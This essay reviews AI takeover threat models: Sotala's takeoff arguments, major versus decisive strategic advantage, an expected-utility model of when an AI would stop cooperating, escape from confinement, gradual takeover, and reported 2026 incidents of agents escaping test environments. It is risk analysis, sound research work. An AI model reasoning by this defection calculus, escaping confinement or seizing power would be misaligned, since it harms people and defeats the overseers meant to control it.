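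Vinding answers that an economy runs mostly on know-how that nobody has written down, such as how to turn the right knobs on an oil rig. AIs would have to learn it by trial and error, so they would need people for a long time. Sotala found this compelling, but less so after recent progress in AI. Such know-how is largely pattern recognition, which AI was rapidly getting better at. DeepMind, for instance, had improved the energy efficiency of Google's data centres by 15 percent, even though engineers had already worked hard on them. Sotala expected gains like this to lead businesses to install more sensors and collect the data that AI still lacked.

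One commenter pointed out that making and transporting things takes time, however fast the AIs think. The commenter thought this would at least rule out takeoffs lasting minutes or days, and that a takeoff might need several decades if progress depended heavily on physical experiments.

### Taking over without a hard takeoff

The speed of a takeoff matters less if an AI can become dangerous without a hard one. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016), Sotala argued that a hard takeoff would be enough to give an AI a decisive strategic advantage, but is not the only way to get one. The more useful question is which skills the AI would have to master, and how well compared with people. If attacking is easier than defending, a small lead in one crucial skill might be enough.

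In Sotala's example, an AI becomes good enough at biological warfare to overwhelm human defences, and moderately good at logistics and production. After plagues have devastated society, it builds its own infrastructure with drone factories that it bought legally. It has to be able to rebuild because, if it relied on human-operated power stations, destroying civilization would cut off its electricity. An AI that cares about people now alive would need gentler methods, which might take more ability.

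The argument depends heavily on attackers having the advantage. Sotala quotes Bruce Schneier, who says that attackers tend to benefit first from new technology, but that for the most part "society still wins" because attackers cannot do enough damage. Sotala's scenario requires AI to make that much damage possible.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. Kokotajlo argued that at several points in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If AI brings something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 times faster, a 3-year lead should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then. If it is 100 times faster, a lead of about 4 months should be enough.

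Technology projects often have leads of that size. Kokotajlo thought a leading AI project could keep or even extend its lead by using everyone's public discoveries while hiding its own. He estimated that in such a soft takeoff, there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single project or AI would be able to take over the world.

By January 2021 Kokotajlo had found a mistake in the argument and explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a project is three years ahead at today's pace and everyone then starts to innovate ten times as fast, its rivals can develop the same ideas in less than four months. The project could stay three years ahead only by hoarding ten times as many ideas. That is very hard if, say, 90 percent of its new ideas come from public research that its rivals can also use.

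The correction largely reverses the original argument. The more widely progress is shared among projects, the less likely one of them is to gain a large enough lead. Kokotajlo still thought a takeover was possible after a soft takeoff, for instance if one company was doing 30 percent of the strategically important research when a takeoff lasting several years began. Sotala's version avoids the mistake because it requires only one skill in which attack outpaces defence, not a general lead in technology.

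### The evidence of 2026

Sotala's expectation about mathematics has held up well. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described them that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The theorem concerns the permanent of a matrix, which has almost the same formula as the determinant. There are efficient ways to calculate the determinant, but the proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix.

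Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean provides the kind of feedback Sotala had in mind, because it lets an AI find out whether its reasoning is valid without testing anything in the outside world. But the theorem doesn't make any software faster, because it proves that no fast method exists. It is strong evidence of AI's mathematical ability, but much weaker evidence that AI can use that ability to improve itself rapidly. Two companies released proofs on the same day, so the result also doesn't suggest that one developer is far ahead.

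METR, an organization that tests AI systems, provides better evidence about speed in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026). METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

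That is very fast, and the tasks are largely in software, the field where Sotala expected self-improvement to begin. But the growth is a steady doubling rather than a sudden jump, and the trend alone cannot show how much of the acceleration comes from AI improving itself. The effort O in Bostrom's equation includes work by people as well as by the AI, and developers have been adding money, chips and staff.

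AI has not yet shown the ability to learn from very little data. The organizers of BabyLM, a 2023 contest for training language models on small amounts of text, estimated that a child hears or reads fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, which is over 100,000 times as much. Needing this much data hardly slows AI down where data is plentiful, but Hibbard's objection still has force where data is scarce and each new observation takes time, as in much of experimental science.

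Sotala later became more doubtful about the methods behind this progress. In an April 2025 post, *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs for AGI*, he described language models failing at simple tasks such as tic-tac-toe. He took the failures as strong evidence that such models would not lead to AGI without a new breakthrough. According to the 2017 paper, progress would be slower if it required genuinely new ideas, as he now thought it did. The mathematical results of 2026 have since made it harder to argue that the models cannot reason in new ways, though a system can prove a deep theorem and still be unreliable at ordinary tasks.

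Forecasts for the next few years differ widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. Erdil was one of the more cautious forecasters, yet he gave a substantial probability to an event that Sotala had only declined to rule out in his paper.

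## The different routes to an AI catastrophe

A sudden leap in ability is only one way in which AI could become dangerous. In 2018 Sotala, in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, broke the possibilities down along five dimensions:

- how great an advantage over humanity the AI gains
- how capable it must be before acting against people makes sense for it
- where its capability comes from
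- how it becomes free to act
- whether there is one AI or several

Sotala started from the fault tree in Barrett and Baum's *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016). A fault tree is a diagram that traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. In the first branch of this one, an AI becomes superintelligent and gains a decisive strategic advantage. In the second, its actions are unsafe. A catastrophe requires both. Sotala kept the two branches but broadened the first.

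### A lower bar than world domination

An AI can cause a catastrophe without being able to dominate the world. Sotala imagines an AI that attacks civilization and kills much of humanity but does not survive the attack. By Bostrom's definition, this AI never had a decisive advantage. Sotala therefore adds a lower level, the major strategic advantage (MSA), which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. A catastrophic risk, as in the earlier survey, is a risk of ten million deaths or more.

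Sotala accepts that it makes sense to prepare for the stronger AI, because safeguards that could handle it would probably handle a weaker one too. But if world domination turned out to be very unlikely, much of the research on AI safety would seem irrelevant even though the lesser danger remained. Some defences might also stop an AI from taking over the world but not from killing millions of people.

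A catastrophe could also make a worse one more likely. Institutions under strain find it harder to coordinate and plan ahead, a situation Bostrom and colleagues call "global turbulence". Another AI project might then go wrong, even if people had shut down the first AI.

Sotala concludes that an AI is much more likely to gain a major advantage than a decisive one. An AI that could take over the world could presumably also kill ten million people, so a major advantage must be at least as easy to gain as a decisive one. He gives no figures for how much easier it is.

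### When an AI would turn against people

In the standard scenario, the AI cooperates until it is in a position to win. Sotala uses a simple model by Carl Shulman to show why it might not wait. A rational AI attacks if

P × EU(success) + (1 − P) × EU(failure) > EU(cooperation),

where P is the AI's own estimate of its chance of success. EU stands for expected utility, or how well the AI expects each outcome to serve its goals. Rearranging gives the chance of success it needs:

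P > [EU(cooperation) − EU(failure)] / [EU(success) − EU(failure)].

Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI, failure 0 and cooperation 60. The AI then does better by not cooperating only if its chance of success is above 60 percent. If it expects people to destroy it soon even if it cooperates, cooperation might be worth only 10, and any chance above 10 percent is enough.

This threshold is higher for an AI that cares about people now alive or relies on them for electricity, although automation reduces that reliance. It is lower for an AI that can hide from retaliation, or that controls an organization nobody can attack without enormous collateral damage. The AI may also want less than world domination. For example, it might threaten limited harm to extort resources.

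Rivals can make even a weak AI act early. In the summary post, Sotala describes two AIs that could each take over the world if they prepared for long enough. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to move first. Suppose, again for illustration, that an AI has a 20 percent chance of success now and would have a 60 percent chance later if no rival moved first. If there is a 75 percent chance that a rival moves first and ruins its plan, waiting gives it only a 0.6 × 0.25 = 15 percent chance. It does better to act now, although it will probably fail. With these odds, the same is true whenever the rival is more than two-thirds likely to move first.

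The calculation assumes that the AI has consistent goals and can judge its odds. Sotala allows that an AI might be irrational in some ways, which could make it attack or hold back when it should not. Two AIs might also make a deal, and then neither would need to hurry.

### Dangerous without a takeoff

Sotala lists two sources of capability that require no takeoff. One is a crucial capability, a single ability strong enough to overcome society's defences. His examples are biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation, and he expects there are others. He argues that an AI needs to excel only in the dimensions of intelligence that matter for doing harm. This is his reply to critics, who sometimes say superintelligence is not worth worrying about because intelligence has many dimensions.

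How capable an AI must be to cause a catastrophe depends on the defences it faces. The same skill in biological warfare is less dangerous to a society that detects outbreaks early and can produce vaccines quickly. On cyberwarfare, Sotala cites research that found a huge number of industrial control systems connected to the internet with no protection. The WannaCry worm of May 2017 infected more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries and disrupted health care. Better defences can therefore make AI less dangerous without any change to the AI itself. A commenter on the 2018 summary noted that work against pandemics or nuclear weapons might also reduce the risk from AI.

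Sotala argues that an AI may not need superhuman ability to cause a catastrophe. The United States and Russia could probably already kill most of humanity with nuclear weapons, and he thinks the values of the people in charge have prevented this. But those people command arsenals that states spent decades building. An AI would first have to gain access to comparable means, which could be much harder than using them.

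The other source is a gradual shift of power. An AI that runs a company can take in more information than human managers, and office politics don't slow it down. Once some companies benefit from this, their competitors have to follow. In the 2016 post on decisive advantages, Sotala adds that automating routine work leaves mostly work that requires flexibility, which increases the incentive to build general AI. Each step is profitable, so there may never be an obvious moment to stop.

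Fear of expensive mistakes could slow this down, especially at established companies. Sotala replies that startups have less to lose, and that trading firms still trust algorithms with enormous sums even after a software fault cost Knight Capital $440 million in 2012. That is good evidence that firms will accept large financial risks, but they may not notice a slow loss of control as easily as a sudden loss of money.

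### How an AI could become free to act

An AI might escape confinement by manipulating people or exploiting a technical weakness, although Sotala thinks careful design might prevent this. Confinement also works only if everyone who has a dangerous AI wants to confine it. Sotala gives five reasons why someone might not:

- **Competition.** Armed forces want human operators to supervise robotic weapons instead of approving each attack. Autonomous drones do not need a radio link that an enemy can jam, and they can react faster than a pilot.
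- **Crime or terrorism.** The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki argues that if someone gives an AI a general goal such as profit and the AI chooses to commit a crime, prosecutors may be unable to convict that person of the crime.
- **Ethics.** A designer may come to see an AI as something like a child that deserves its freedom.
- **Confidence.** Developers may believe, rightly or wrongly, that their AI is too weak to be dangerous or that it shares human values.
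- **Desperation.** Someone close to death, or on the losing side of a war, may accept a small chance that the AI will save them.

A confined AI might also be in control because people follow its advice. Employees who follow a trusted system's recommendations are hard to blame if things go wrong. Sotala cites cases collected by Cathy O'Neil in which schools fired teachers whom a model had rated as ineffective, and courts gave harsher sentences to people whom a model had rated as likely to reoffend. Some of the people involved doubted the results but accepted them unless they could prove the model wrong. This is among the best-supported parts of the chapter, because people already deferred to much simpler systems.

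### One AI or several

In *AI risk model*, Sotala (2016) expected competition to produce several AIs, unless building one required a rare insight or very expensive hardware, or governments restricted who could do it. Safe AIs might then help defend people against dangerous ones. But Sotala points out that the defenders have to succeed every time, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. In another invented example, if 20 AIs each had an independent 5 percent chance of escaping control, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one did.

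A commenter suggested keeping people involved wherever specialized AIs connect to each other. Sotala replied that slow human decisions would put such a system at a disadvantage against more autonomous competitors. The commenter answered that the law could require human involvement, as it does with autopilots. Such a law would remove the disadvantage only if every serious competitor had to obey it.

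### Two scenarios

Sotala combines the dimensions into four example scenarios. Two of them involve neither superintelligence nor world domination:

| Dimension | The gradual takeover | The wars of the desperate AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic advantage | Major | Major |
| Threshold for non-cooperation | High | Low |
| Source of capability | Gradual shift of power | Crucial capabilities |
| Way of gaining autonomy | Release for economic reasons | Escape |
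| Number of AIs | Several | Several |

In the gradual takeover, companies, governments and individuals hand tasks to specialized AIs and come to depend on them. Some of these systems gain general intelligence through upgrades and end up making all the decisions. People know this is risky, but the AIs are profitable and provide things people want, at least for a while.

In the "wars of the desperate AIs" scenario, many developers build AIs that are only moderately capable and do not share human values. Each AI suspects that another may soon overtake it, so it acts against people despite poor odds of success. Some of these AIs do catastrophic damage before anyone can contain them. Better confinement would help a great deal in this scenario, but it would do little against the gradual takeover, in which people deliberately give AIs control.

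### Do more routes mean more risk?

Sotala's summary table lists nine sources of capability and nine ways of gaining autonomy, counting subtypes. With two levels of advantage and a choice between one AI and several, that makes 324 combinations. The risk depends on how likely each route is and how much the routes have in common, so the number of combinations is a poor measure of it.

As another illustration, if three independent routes each have a 10 percent chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1 percent. But the routes might all need one shared condition that has a 20 percent chance, with each route then having an independent 50 percent chance. Each route would still have a 10 percent chance overall, but the total would fall to 0.2 × (1 − 0.5³) = 17.5 percent. Adding more such routes could never raise the total above 20 percent.

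Most of the routes in Sotala's framework share a condition of this kind, since they require an AI whose values conflict with humanity's. A reliable way of giving AIs good values would block many of them at once, though not those in which criminals choose the AI's goals. One route can also become more likely as another becomes less likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that if takeover by a misaligned AI proved unrealistic, catastrophic misuse of AI might become more likely.

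The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* notes that real disasters can combine both structures. Its example of a conjunctive model is Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), first made public in April 2021. Carlsmith's argument has six premises about what happens by 2070:

1. Building powerful AI that plans and understands power becomes possible and affordable.
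2. There are strong incentives to build it.
3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive.
4. Some unsafe systems seek power in very harmful ways.
5. Humanity permanently loses power as a result.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and arrived at about 5 percent overall. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to over 10 percent. Six premises at about 61 percent each multiply to 5 percent, and six at 68 percent multiply to 10 percent, so small changes to each premise can double the result.

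In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of MIRI (2021) called 5 percent "much too low". In a 2022 essay, which the EA Forum uses as its example of a disjunctive model, he argued that many separate things have to go right for humanity to survive. He put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90 percent. His argument reverses the critics' arithmetic, because each further requirement makes survival less likely. Soares acknowledged that the requirements are correlated, since a society competent enough to meet one would be more likely to meet the others.

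Neither way of listing the steps settles how likely a catastrophe is, and Sotala gives no probabilities for his routes.

Commenters on LessWrong pressed Sotala on this in 2016. One objected that he had left out many things that would have to go right for the AI, and everything people might do to stop it. For instance, an AI's first escape attempt could fail because of an ordinary software crash. Sotala asked whether the critic was assuming that there would only ever be one AI, that nobody would release it, and that it could not gain control while confined. He also said that one should first work out what would happen without human countermeasures, then look for the best places to intervene. That is a sensible way to plan safeguards, but as a forecast it would overstate the danger, because people would react.

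Another commenter asked in 2018 whether the argument was meant to persuade sceptics or to guide safeguards. Sotala answered that it was meant for both, but that it was hard to name the right safeguards in advance. For example, if many companies began running their daily business with early forms of AGI, regulation might help, but its details would matter a great deal.

### Similar ideas since 2018

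Later writers have developed related ideas, though the resemblance alone does not show that Sotala influenced them. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive AI catastrophe from an accumulative one, in which smaller harms weaken society until it can no longer withstand a shock. An accumulative catastrophe is close to global turbulence, but it can begin with harms far below Sotala's bar of ten million deaths. Bales (2025) describes a related threat as complementary to Kasirzadeh's.

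In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. If AI replaces both, people could lose influence even if no AI tries to take it. This goes further than Sotala's gradual takeover, where the danger is that the AIs may eventually stop being docile.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sorts AI catastrophes by seven dimensions and maps pathways to them. Its motivation is much like Sotala's, since there were still few concrete, step-by-step accounts of how AI could get from its current abilities to a catastrophe.

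### The routes in 2026

Evidence on biological capabilities is mixed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models did not significantly affect whether they completed a core set of tasks. That is somewhat reassuring about novices, but the models dated from mid-2025, and the trial did not test what experts could do with AI.

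AI companies now set thresholds for particular dangerous abilities, much as Sotala proposed asking how capable an AI must be in one domain to be dangerous. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which covers existing weapons. In November it judged that the later Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that testing for such thresholds would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

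More direct evidence about escape comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters reported in December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies. The incidents show that confinement can fail in practice and that escape and hacking can go together, but not that the agents wanted to be free or could have done catastrophic damage.

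The gradual shift of power is harder to check for with capability thresholds, which measure what a model can do. This route depends on how much companies and governments have come to rely on the model and whether they could still manage without it.
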